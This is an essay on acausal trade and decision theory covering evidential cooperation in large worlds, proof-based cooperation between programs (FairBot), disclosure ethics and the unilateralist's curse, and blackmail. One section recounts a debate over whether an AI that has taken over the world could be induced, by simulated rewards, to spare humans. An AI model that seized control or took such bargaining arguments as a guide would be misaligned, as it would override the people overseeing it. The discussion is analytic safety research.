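One proposed mechanism relies on similar agents making the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" and illustrated it with a game for twenty players who can't communicate. Each may ask for a prize of a billion dollars, but nobody gets it unless exactly one player asks. If everyone reasons the same way, always asking and never asking both fail. The best common rule is to ask with a probability of 1 in 20, which gives a 38% chance that somebody wins.

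In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld applied this idea to a very large universe, an approach now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Such a universe probably contains many agents who reason much as Anna does but have different goals. If she puts some effort into their goals, that is evidence that they put some effort into hers. She needs a rough idea of what such agents want, but not a detailed model of any one of them. Under FDT, the similarity also has to lie in shared reasoning.

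A large number of partners can make up for a weak correlation. Suppose Anna loses 1 by doing a favour, and a million similar agents could each do her a favour worth 0.01. If her decision raises each agent's chance of doing so by *d*, she expects to gain 10,000 × *d* − 1, so cooperating is worthwhile whenever *d* is above 0.0001, compared with 0.1 when Ben was her only partner.

This depends on one favour being able to help many agents at once. If each agent can do only 10 units of good and must divide it among a million others, each favour is worth 0.00001 to Anna, and the threshold is 0.1 again. A large world therefore helps most when the agents' goals overlap. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Oesterheld's calculation was simple and didn't model different players, beliefs or values. The paper claims to give the first formal game-theoretic model of ECL.

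In another kind of acausal trade, the parties may be nothing alike, but each can predict the other. This is the version that needs all of Anna's steps. The predictions could also go on forever, because if Anna simulates Ben, she has to simulate him simulating her, and so on. Since she has never observed Ben, she can only model a type of agent that might exist. There are a great many such types, and some may hate statues. If she thinks agents who would reward her for leaving the stone alone are as common as those who would reward her for carving it, the two offers cancel out. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since the many possible gods want different things.

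Computer programs avoid this guesswork if each can read the other's source code. They can also avoid the endless simulation by proving facts about each other instead of running each other.

### Cooperation by proof

Suppose two players each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other before it moves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, its owner gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

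In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If you know that your opponent has submitted this program, you should submit it too, because you will get 2 and any other program will get you at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing only her own program. But if one player adds a harmless comment to her code, or writes the same program in a different language, both programs defect.

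Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a sturdier program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

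FairBot cooperates with another FairBot, though this is harder to see. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate, so you might expect both to find no proof and defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, every one of them at first either got it wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Call the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" *P*. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *P*, so if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The proof system can itself prove this from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. So a proof of *P* exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. The same argument does not show that they defect, because FairBot's code has no rule to defect when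 it finds a proof of defection.

This version of FairBot may search forever, so nobody could run it on a real computer. A usable version has to stop after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. Löb's theorem then isn't enough, because it guarantees that a proof exists but not that it fits within *k* characters.

Critch fills this gap with a bounded version of the theorem. It concerns a statement *p*(*k*) that depends on a number *k*, such as "two FairBots with search limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the system can prove, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f*(*k*) grows fast enough, the system can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. *f*(*k*) only needs to grow slowly, because most of the proof stays the same as *k* rises and writing *k* takes only about log *k* characters. FairBot's search limit grows in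 proportion to *k*, so the proof fits within the limit once *k* is large enough.

Critch shows that the two programs will cooperate even if they have different code and different search limits, provided that each limit is large enough and each program is "fair", meaning that it cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Each must also allow for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. This is a big improvement on checking for identical code, but the theorem doesn't specify how large the limits must be, and a blind search through every possible 100-character text is already far beyond any computer.

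Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that would cooperate even if FairBot defected. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against such a program while still cooperating with FairBot and with copies of itself. PrudentBot checks what its opponent would do against a program that always defects, to find out whether the opponent's cooperation is conditional. Anna needs to know the same thing about Ben.

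Critch thinks FairBot poses a problem for CDT when two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so under CDT the second program would seem to do better by printing "defect" and collecting 3 instead of 2. Critch answers that this outcome is impossible, because the first program cooperates only if it has proved that the second will. This is Newcomb's problem with a proof in place of the prediction. A causal decision theorist can still recommend *submitting* FairBot, because the other program will read its code, so the choice of code causally affects the other program's move.

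More recent work uses language models. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests them in games where players submit programs that read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters because the original approach has serious practical problems. An approximate interpreter may be much easier to run than a proof search, but it lacks the guarantee that made FairBot safe from exploitation.

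These results show that unlike agents can cooperate once each knows exactly how the other decides. Distant traders like Anna and Ben lack that knowledge, so the results don't show that they can trade. Somebody has to give each program the other's code, which is a form of contact.

### Which deal, and with whom

Programs that can read each other's code may cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that players can still submit programs that ignore their input. If both submit a program that always defects, neither player can do better by changing her own, so mutual defection is an equilibrium. There are also many cooperative equilibria. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, conditional programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure on her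 own.

Ordinary traders would haggle, but Anna and Ben have to pick the same deal separately. Suppose they have three to choose from:

| Deal | Anna's gain | Ben's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 18 | 81 |
| B | 14 | 5 | 19 | 70 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 17 | 60 |

Anna likes B best and Ben likes C best. B has the highest sum of gains, while A has the highest product, so John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product, selects A. The sum depends on the units. If Ben measures his gains in units half the size, his figures double and C has the highest sum, but A still has the highest product. That is an argument for Nash's rule, but it helps Anna only if Ben also finds it convincing. If she does her part of B while he does his part of C, neither gets the deal they expected.

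Some possible partners won't give anything back. Suppose Ben has a neighbour who also likes statues but follows CDT. The neighbour gains 10 from Anna's statue and gives nothing, while Ben gains 9. Anna can't carve a statue that pleases only the people who reciprocate. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that traders won't necessarily be common among powerful agents just because they get the benefits of cooperation. Agents can follow a theory that recommends the choice with the highest expected value, as the theory calculates it, without ending up with more resources than everyone else. Anna therefore needs some other reason to think that other agents follow a theory like hers.

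Cooperation between copies in adjoining rooms is weak evidence about trade without contact. In *“Fully” acausal trade*, Armstrong distinguishes these copies, who will deal with each other after they choose, from copies in different universes, who never will. He calls only the second case "fully" acausal. His simple method for breaking acausal trades works in that case but fails for copies in adjoining rooms. One commenter replied that the prospect of future dealings dominates the adjoining-room case, so it is mostly not acausal. Another thought the underlying phenomenon was the same in both cases and only the circumstances differed.

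Both commenters may be right. The copies' reasoning links their choices equally well at any distance, but copies who will meet again also have ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as gratitude and fear of retaliation. If two neighbouring copies cooperate, it is hard to tell whether the cause was their linked reasoning or these ordinary reasons.

### Buying safety in another branch

The most detailed dispute about a particular acausal trade concerns quantum branches and the risk that an AI with goals unlike ours takes over the world. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares argued that humans shouldn't expect decision theory to save them, because an AI that follows FDT will cooperate only if doing so gets it more of what it is aiming for, such as paperclips. It also has no reason to honour a bargain with people who can't tell whether it will. If they would release it either way, it loses nothing by breaking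 the bargain.

Matolcsi (2024) replied in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that Soares had not considered the strongest proposal. In some branches, humans may build an AI that shares their goals and come to control a large part of the universe. They could then simulate many societies that are about to build AI. If a simulated AI takes over but leaves the humans on Earth alive and free, the simulators reward it with ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, the simulators stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

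An AI that takes over our world would have to give some probability, *s*, to being in one of these simulations. By sparing the humans, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one planet, the Earth, if it is not. An AI that values every planet equally should spare them when 10 × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*, that is, when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi offers only rewards, because an offer that left the AI worse off for having been created might count as a threat.

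Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade, because humans in the lucky branches give up resources to save those in the unlucky ones. But an AI that follows CDT could accept the offer too, because if it is in a simulation, sparing the humans causes the reward. A CDT agent can take one box for the same reason if she suspects that she is the predictor's simulation. One reason Matolcsi gives for running the simulations instead of relying on prediction alone is that the first AI to take over may not follow a decision theory that favours acausal trade.

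Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough to offer. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that 20% of the branches that start from today succeed, because the outcome may already be almost settled, though nobody yet knows which way. If success required 75 fair quantum coin tosses to come out right, the surviving branches would have only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, about 1 part in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave up all their matter, they would struggle to secure a single star for the branches that failed.

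Matolcsi answered that humans in a branch that split off as long as 200 years ago might make the same offer, provided their civilisation was similar enough to ours. Soares agreed that older branches have better odds, but thought that their survivors, though more numerous, would have little reason to favour us over the vast number of other doomed populations they could choose from. Survivors in a recently separated branch would feel that they were saving themselves, but there would be hardly any of them.

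In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Ryan Greenblatt used Soares's own career to argue that the odds couldn't be as low as 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares's birth, which Greenblatt guessed was about 35 years ago, depended on a little quantum randomness. If his work lowers the risk of a takeover by even one in ten billion, then a very small quantum change before his birth could shift the odds by that much, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares accepted that 75 well-chosen quantum events would very probably be enough if they started 50 years ago. He guessed that it would take more than 75 if they started now, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail. The argument makes 2⁻⁷⁵ hard to believe for branches that split decades ago, but it doesn't show that the survivors are common. Greenblatt conceded that odds of one in ten billion would still make trade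 difficult.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore the humans. He thought the number of simulations shouldn't matter anyway, and that humans could expect a share roughly in proportion to their chance of winning. Matolcsi replied that even a small share would be enough to get humans one planet. Soares added that AIs in other branches might compete with humans by offering two of their own planets for one of ours.

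Wei Dai doubted that anyone could promise to pay, because nothing people do today would bind their descendants, who will be safe by then and may prefer to keep their planets. Matolcsi had wanted to make a commitment for this reason. Another commenter answered that a young AI wouldn't know what the descendants would do either, and would put the chance of payment at about a half. The AI should then spare the humans if *s* is above 1/6. The deal could still work on this estimate, but the estimate is a guess about people who would have strong reasons to back out.

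Soares had also argued that the survivors couldn't work out which AIs had arisen in other branches, and would waste resources trying to trade with countless AIs that never existed. He withdrew this objection after he and Matolcsi tried to agree on the terms of a bet, because Matolcsi had persuaded him that the simulators could watch their own part of the universe for living species that were about to release a dangerous AI, and use those as their sample. Soares still thought that the scheme then amounted to local aliens buying the humans, or stored copies of them, from the AI. Some aliens might be honouring a kind of contract and others acting on a whim, so he expected the result to be strange rather than nice.

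The concession is real, but it covers only the problem of identifying the other party. The two sides still disagree about how many branches survive and how much the people in them would give in exchange. The thread also links to later posts, including one from May 2025 on whether civilisations should randomise if one survivor can rescue the others, and one from February 2026 on whether AIs that seek reward would respond to distant incentives.

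Oliver Habryka thought the answer might not matter much for what people should do now. In his view, trade between branches multiplies the value of success without changing which outcomes are better. People who care about the other branches should still try to make their own branch succeed, because a branch that fails has nothing to offer in trade.

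## What a decision to publish or withhold could change elsewhere

A scientific paper can inform only people who can get access to it. If a researcher publishes a method for making a virus more infectious, her readers learn the method, and so may someone who finds the paper in an archive a century later. Nobody learns it in another quantum branch or in a region of the universe too distant for the paper to reach. But her counterparts there may use the same reasoning to decide whether to publish, so their decisions may vary with hers.

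What reaches her readers can differ from what she chose. Suppose she decides to publish, but a fault at the printer's turns every page into gibberish. Her readers learn nothing, yet her counterparts are just as likely to have decided to publish as if the printing had gone well. If she instead decides to withhold the paper and a colleague leaks it, her readers learn everything in it, but she and any counterpart who shares her reasoning still decided against publishing.

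Her counterparts may follow the same disclosure policy, a rule for what to publish, share or withhold and in which circumstances, even if they have different papers. For example, if she withholds any method that would help someone start an epidemic, a counterpart working on a different virus may withhold such methods too.

The next four cases are original illustrations, not examples from the literature.

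### Copies who never affect each other

Suppose publishing would do a net harm of 4 in the researcher's own branch. Exact copies of her face the same decision in other branches, making *n* branches in all, and she cares about them equally. Under CDT, she compares a loss of 4 from publishing with a loss of 0 from withholding, so she withholds. Under FDT, she imagines all the copies choosing together, so the loss from publishing becomes 4 × *n* and she still withholds. If the copies are imperfect, so that each one's choice depends on hers to degree *d*, publishing leads to a loss of 4 × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *d*), which is greater than 0 for any positive *d*.

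A million branches would make her decision matter more but give her no reason to change it. The same is true if publishing does net good, and she then publishes under either theory.

Her decision can change if she weighs a personal loss against effects everywhere. Suppose withholding would lose her a promotion she values at 10. Under CDT she publishes, because 10 is more than the local harm of 4. But suppose there are six counterparts elsewhere and *d* is 0.3 for each. Publishing is then associated with a total expected harm of 4 + 6 × 0.3 × 4, or 11.2, so she withholds if she counts effects everywhere. With five counterparts, the total would be 10 and she would be indifferent.

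This works only if she cares about the harm in other branches but not about her counterparts' promotions. If she values their careers as she does her own, publishing is worth 10 − 4 in every branch, and correlation again only multiplies that value. This combination of attitudes is a little odd but perhaps not rare, since many people care whether distant strangers live or die, and very few care whether those strangers get promoted.

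Adding up the branches also assumes that what happens in one doesn't change how much it matters what happens in another. Suppose instead that she cares above all that at least one of ten branches escapes a catastrophe. Either publishing or withholding would cause it, the same one in every branch, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If all ten copies reason their way to the same act, there is a 50% chance that they lose every branch. If each copy tosses a coin instead, that chance falls to 1 in 1,024. But most people would also care how many branches survived, and the more they care about that, the weaker the case for tossing a coin.

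### Two laboratories in one world

In the next case, two laboratories have each made a finding, and each can harm the other by publishing. A laboratory gains 3 in prestige and funding by publishing its own finding, but every publication lowers each laboratory's payoff by 2, perhaps because it helps criminals who threaten them both. The table shows one laboratory's net payoff.

| This laboratory's choice | The other withholds | The other publishes |
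|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | −2 |
| Publish | 1 | −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Publishing is better by 1 in either column, so under CDT both laboratories publish and each gets −1, when each would have got 0 if neither had published.

Let *a* be the probability that the other laboratory publishes if this one does, and *b* the probability that it publishes if this one withholds. The expected values are

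publish: 3 − 2 − 2 × *a* = 1 − 2 × *a*

withhold: −2 × *b*

Withholding is better when 2 × *a* − 2 × *b* is more than 1, which means that *a* − *b*, or *d*, is above one half. That is a high threshold for two groups of people. A guess of 0.3 for researchers with the same training would be well below it. The threshold drops with more laboratories, because each of them adds a possible harm. If there are *m* others, all linked to this one to the same degree, the threshold is 1/(2 × *m*). With two others it is 0.25, so 0.3 would be enough.

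The promotion and the laboratories follow one general rule. Let *g* be what an agent gains for herself by publishing, *h* the harm from her own publication, and *H* the total harm if all the others publish, counting only harm she cares about. Correlation changes her decision when

*h* < *g* < *h* + *d* × *H*

If *g* is below *h*, she withholds even under CDT. If *g* is above the upper limit, she publishes under every theory. Correlation affects her decision only when *g* is between *h* and the upper limit, where publishing is a net benefit for her but would be a bad idea if everyone who thinks like her did it.

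The rule also assumes that every publication does further damage. If both laboratories have found the same thing, criminals may learn nothing new from the second paper. Suppose each laboratory loses 2 only once, even if both publish, and still gains 3 from publishing. Then publishing is worth 1 whatever the other laboratory does, withholding is worth at most 0, and no value of *d* favours withholding.

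Two laboratories in one world can also sign an agreement or ask a funder to penalise either one that defects. These measures work at any value of *d*, even if the laboratories reason quite differently. Correlation would be the main consideration only if the laboratories couldn't communicate or couldn't trust an agreement.

### An entrusted secret

A source has a finding that would be worth 100 to the researcher even if she kept it to herself. The source will share it only if she predicts that the researcher will stay silent. Publishing it would bring the researcher another 10. If the source is right 90% of the time, whichever policy the researcher follows, the two policies are worth

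stay silent: 0.9 × 100 = 90

publish: 0.1 × (100 + 10) = 11

This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with keeping a secret in place of paying the fare. Once the source has confided in her, the researcher gets 110 from publishing and 100 from staying silent, so if she cares about nothing else, she publishes under both CDT and EDT, but she stays silent under FDT.

The researcher's silence "affects" the source's earlier choice only in the sense that both depend on how the researcher reasons. If she publishes after all, the source still told her, but misjudged what she would do.

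With these payoffs, silence is the better policy whenever the source's accuracy is above 11/21, or about 52%, so she does not have to be very perceptive. She has to be more accurate if the researcher has more to gain by publishing. At 90% accuracy, publishing would have to add more than 800 to be the better policy, compared with more than 50 at 60% accuracy.

The same argument can favour publishing. Suppose a whistleblower gives documents only to journalists he expects to print them. The documents are worth 100 to a journalist as background for her other work, and printing them would cost her 10 in legal fees. If the whistleblower's predictions are again 90% accurate, a policy of printing is worth 0.9 × (100 − 10), or 81, to her, and a policy of not printing is worth 0.1 × 100, or 10. Under FDT she prints the documents, even though once she has them she could save the legal fees by not printing.

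Several writers have defended keeping confidences on similar grounds. Christiano (2013), in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, proposes a moral theory on which the right action is the one that would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. A friend would not have confided in you if your theory had recommended betraying her, so the theory recommends keeping her secret. *Taking integrity literally* quotes another of Christiano's rules. When he imagines choosing an action, he pretends that choosing it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is considering breaking a promise, he therefore weighs the downside of the other person having known that he would. This rule is stricter than FDT because it assumes the source would certainly foresee a betrayal, whereas an FDT agent assumes she has only as much foresight as she really has.

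Critch's *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb’s Problem* directly connects the idea to Newcomb's problem. Critch argues that it can be rational to act in a trustworthy way purely "to have deserved that trust in the past". A causal decision theorist will reply, as she did about the hitchhiker, that she has already received that trust, whatever she does now. In practice the two sides will seldom disagree about what to do, since a person who betrays a source usually loses the next one, and they will disagree only when that person could be sure that nobody would ever find out.

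### A partner with no contact

In the last case, the researcher considers withholding her finding because she hopes a distant agent will do her a favour in return. Her position is like Anna's with the statue. If her loss and the favour are the same size as Anna's, she should withhold the finding only if *d* is above 0.1.

The distant agent can't read her journal and will never know whether her paper appeared in it, so neither publishing nor withholding gives him any information. He can respond only to a policy he can already model from what he knows about agents like her. Her decision bears on his only if his model of her gives the same answer as her own reasoning.

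She therefore can't advertise to distant partners. An essay announcing that she withholds dangerous findings for their sake would reach only her neighbours. It might persuade some of them to do the same, and a partner with a good enough model of her civilisation might have accounted for that, but he would be relying on the model and not on the essay. Nor can she reveal a secret to him by publishing it. Her writing can reach other agents through ordinary causation if they can read it, such as a rival in a negotiation or an AI that somebody builds in her own future, like the one in a post that Yudkowsky deleted from LessWrong in 2010.

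### The unilateralist's curse

A better-known argument for caution about publishing looks similar but needs no link between anyone's choices. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes common knowledge.

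In one model, several people can each release a finding, and each wants to do so only if it would be good for everyone. Each person estimates the value of releasing it, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person publishes by mistake if her error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58%.

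| Number of people who could publish | Chance that someone does, if the true value is −1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in the model is selfish, and their estimates are right on average. But the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and the more people there are, the further above the true value that estimate tends to be.

None of this requires an acausal premise. Since the errors are independent, once the researcher knows her own estimate, her decision gives her no further evidence about what the others will do, and *d* is 0. The harm comes from the text's ordinary effect on its readers, and the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose for people who can't communicate is ordinary too. Her decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else stays silent. If they do, they probably think less of the idea than she does, so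 she should estimate the finding's value on the assumption that hers is the highest estimate. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids for the same reason, because winning would mean that everybody else thought the item was worth less. The researcher treats the others' silence as evidence about the finding, without supposing that she can control whether they stay silent.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such people should be if the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should publish only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. This caution sacrifices little of the benefit from publishing. If four people face a finding whose true value is −1, the higher bar cuts the chance of publication from about 50% to 9%. If the value is +1, the chance falls only from 99.9%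 to 94%.

### Where correlation adds nothing

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* uses a simpler version of the problem to show that acting on your own impression isn't even a stable rule for people who think clearly. Suppose fifteen scientists each get an impression of whether a paper would be good or harmful. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and each impression is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression reasons that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they all follow their impressions, their silence means all fourteen were unfavourable, and the odds that the paper is good are less than one in a million. So she should stay silent whatever she thinks. But the others can reason the same way. If they would stay silent whatever they thought, she learns nothing from their silence, so she should trust her own impression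 and publish.

The way out is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish with some probability *s*, chosen so that she is indifferent between the two options. If the paper is good, each of the others stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75 × *s*. If it is harmful, each stays silent with probability 1 − 0.25 × *s*. She is indifferent when

0.75 × (1 − 0.75 × *s*)¹⁴ = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25 × *s*)¹⁴

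which makes *s* about 14.5%. The results are better than those of naive unilateralism but still poor, and a majority vote does far better than either:

| Rule for fifteen scientists | A harmful paper appears | A good paper doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Publish on a favourable impression | 98.7% | Almost never |
| Publish with probability 14.5% on a favourable impression | 43% | 18% |
| Take a majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

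The scientist found her 14.5% by causal reasoning, taking what the others do as given. An FDT agent would look for the value of *s* that would give the best results if all fifteen scientists used it, and would also get 14.5%.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) explains this agreement. It considers agents who want the same things, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate. It proves that if they all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. Expected value is linear in each agent's probabilities, so when one of *n* identical agents shifts her strategy, the effect equals the first-order effect of all of them shifting theirs by 1/*n* as much. Since no small shift by everyone can improve on the best shared strategy, no shift by one agent can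 either.

The two laboratories are different because their goals conflict. Their best common policy is to withhold, but each would gain 1 by publishing while the other withholds, since the prestige goes to the laboratory that publishes. So it matters whether the people who hold a dangerous finding disagree about the facts or compete for the credit. If they only disagree about the facts, a follower of CDT can reach the best common policy without relying on logical correlation.

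Armstrong's result still leaves a small role for logical correlation. He shows that when the best strategy involves randomising, a single agent can change her probabilities without changing the expected outcome. CDT therefore gives the scientist no reason either to depart from 14.5% or to stick to it. She does have a reason to stick to it if she thinks the other fourteen would change their probabilities along with her.

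If logical correlation applies to the curse, the finders could share a bar that an estimate must clear before they publish. They would still be applying the same reasoning to different evidence. The finder who is tempted to publish usually has the most favourable evidence, and the others may well be withholding, so it is an easy mistake to assume that if one publishes, they all will. But if one finder lowered the bar for herself, she would be lowering it for all of them, and whichever finder had the largest error would then be more likely to publish.

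### Does caution have a good record?

Bostrom and colleagues derive a "principle of conformity" from their argument. When several people could each act alone for the common good, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the bias if everyone did the same. They could vote or pool their evidence, although pooling evidence about a dangerous finding may itself be the disclosure in dispute. If they can't communicate, each could decide to publish only if she thinks most of those able to publish would be in favour. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines.

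The principle can also support publishing. If a paper needs the consent of every co-author, the most pessimistic one can block it, and good papers will go unpublished too often. Each co-author should therefore be more reluctant to refuse than her own estimate suggests.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that people who acted alone seem, historically, to have been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access presumably thought that nobody should. If he had imagined a vote among those colleagues, the papers would have stayed secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider electorate. They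 also suggest that scholars used to be much too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. All of this is possible, but allowing a wider electorate gives anyone who wants to publish a lot of freedom to choose voters who agree with her.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument and asks how often it matters in practice. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer has flagged possible side effects, because many later tests exist to catch them. Innovators in a market are supposed to back ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks individual caution matters most where society has no such safeguards, as with new technologies, weakly regulated fields, and small risks of enormous harm. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous,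 whose defenders relied on the usual internal reviews and on general arguments for pursuing knowledge.

This seems right about drugs, which a regulator can stop at a later stage. It is less reassuring about publication, because nobody can make readers forget a method.

### If someone else will publish anyway

Estimates of the harm a publication would do usually account for what others are likely to release. Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends asking how "potent" a piece of information is, meaning roughly how many people it could affect and how badly, and then how "counterfactually rare" it is. Information is counterfactually rare if few other people have it or will get it soon. For example, everyone now knows that nuclear weapons are possible, so controlling uranium is more useful than trying to hide that fact.

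This causal test treats what the others will do as a fact to be estimated. Treating it that way can mislead the researcher if the others share her reasoning. Suppose everyone who has the finding thinks, "Somebody else is bound to publish it, so I may as well." They all publish, and each one's prediction about the others turns out to be correct.

In 1939, Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting a uranium atom released more neutrons than it took to start the process, and realised that a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he resolved to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same for similar reasons. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. If the other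 scientists were reasoning as he was, their decisions to stay silent were linked to his. But the war gave them all the same new reason to talk, so their shared reasoning could just as easily have led them all to break their silence.

Some advice about dangerous ideas doesn't rely on correlation between people's decisions, even though it sounds as if it does. A commenter on the Convergence Analysis post quotes Critch, who said in a 2017 podcast that if a hundred people each have an idea with a 1% chance of causing human extinction, there is a good chance that one of them will cause it. (If the risks are independent, the chance is 63%.) He advised anyone with such an idea to tell three trusted people, wait a few days, and then widen the circle slowly, as a software company tests a new feature on a few users first. Critch was proposing a rule for everybody, but his advice could influence many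 people by ordinary means because he was speaking to all of them. A single listener doesn't need to believe that ninety-nine others will copy her, since a 1% chance of extinction is reason enough to wait a few days.

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, explicitly appeals to FDT in its internal disclosure policy, which covers information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. The company sorts projects into secret, private and public ones, and requires a written list of everyone who knows each secret. The considerations behind the policy include, without explanation, "Functional Decision Theory. Don't mess it up for everyone." Perhaps the idea is that an employee with a tempting excuse to talk should assume that everyone with an equally tempting excuse will talk too. In a similar spirit, Conjecture tells employees to consider not just whether their own partner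 is trustworthy, but also whether they want all their colleagues to make that judgement about theirs.

Conjecture's policy gives a 21% chance that thirty people all keep a secret if each does so with probability 95%, which assumes that they act independently. Suppose a leak does 100 units of harm, however many people leak, and telling a friend is worth 30 units to one employee. If the thirty act independently, there is only a 23% chance that the other twenty-nine all stay silent, so her own leak adds 23 units of expected harm, and under CDT she tells her friend. If they reason so similarly that they all keep the secret or all leak it, she compares 30 with the full 100 and says nothing.

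Conjecture also protects its secrets in ordinary ways, by firing anyone who leaks on purpose and warning that a leaker's reputation in a small field will never recover. These measures deter employees who have never heard of FDT, whereas the argument from correlation works only if all the others reason as she does. If even one of the twenty-nine leaks for his own reasons, her silence won't keep the secret.

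## Threats: when to refuse them and whether the theory favours making them

If Anna would carve a statue because she expects Ben to plant a forest in return, she might also carve one because she expects him to burn down a forest if she doesn't. Some critics therefore suspect that acausal reasoning exposes people to blackmail, but FDT's supporters claim that FDT protects people from it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas", since nobody gains by trying to extort money from someone who won't pay.

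### Threats and trades

A threat is a policy of harming someone unless they comply, even though doing so also makes the threatener worse off. Harm is measured against a baseline, usually what would have happened if the two parties had never interacted. A trade leaves both parties better off than this baseline, whereas a threat leaves the target worse off even if they comply.

Suppose Ben already has a forest and will spare it only if Anna carves a statue. He is threatening her if he would burn it only to put pressure on her, because without her he would have left the trees alone. He is offering a trade if he was going to clear the land for farming anyway.

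People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the baseline. In an invented example, a security researcher finds a flaw in a company's software. Publishing it would cost the company $100,000, and she offers to keep quiet for $20,000. She publishes every flaw she finds, so she thinks the deal saves the company $80,000. But she examined this company's software only because she thought the owners would pay. They reply that if she hadn't been after their money, nobody would have found the flaw, so the deal leaves them $20,000 worse off. "If the two had never interacted" could mean a world without the negotiation, as she assumes, or one without the search, as the owners assume.

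One alternative is to compare the target's prospects just before she hears from the other party with her prospects just after, and to call the message a threat if it is bad news. But this test would also count a doctor who tells you that you have a treatable disease and then names her fee. Some sceptics go too far and conclude that "blackmail" is just a name for demands that people have already decided to refuse, though nobody would mistake Ben the arsonist for Ben the farmer. Still, anyone who plans to accept trades and refuse threats has to be able to tell them apart, and the other party has a reason to make that difficult. The security researcher, for instance, could make a habit of publishing so that her demands look like offers.

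An FDT agent refuses a demand if a policy of refusing would have better results than a policy of giving in. FDT doesn't use a baseline, and the decision doesn't depend on whether the demand is called a threat.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares test the theories with a problem called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it online, which would do $1,000,000 of damage to each of them. Once the program is running, it will stop only if the agent sends him $1,000 within 24 hours; even he can't stop it. He can predict her perfectly, and he runs the program only if he predicts that she will pay. She then gets a letter saying that the program is running.

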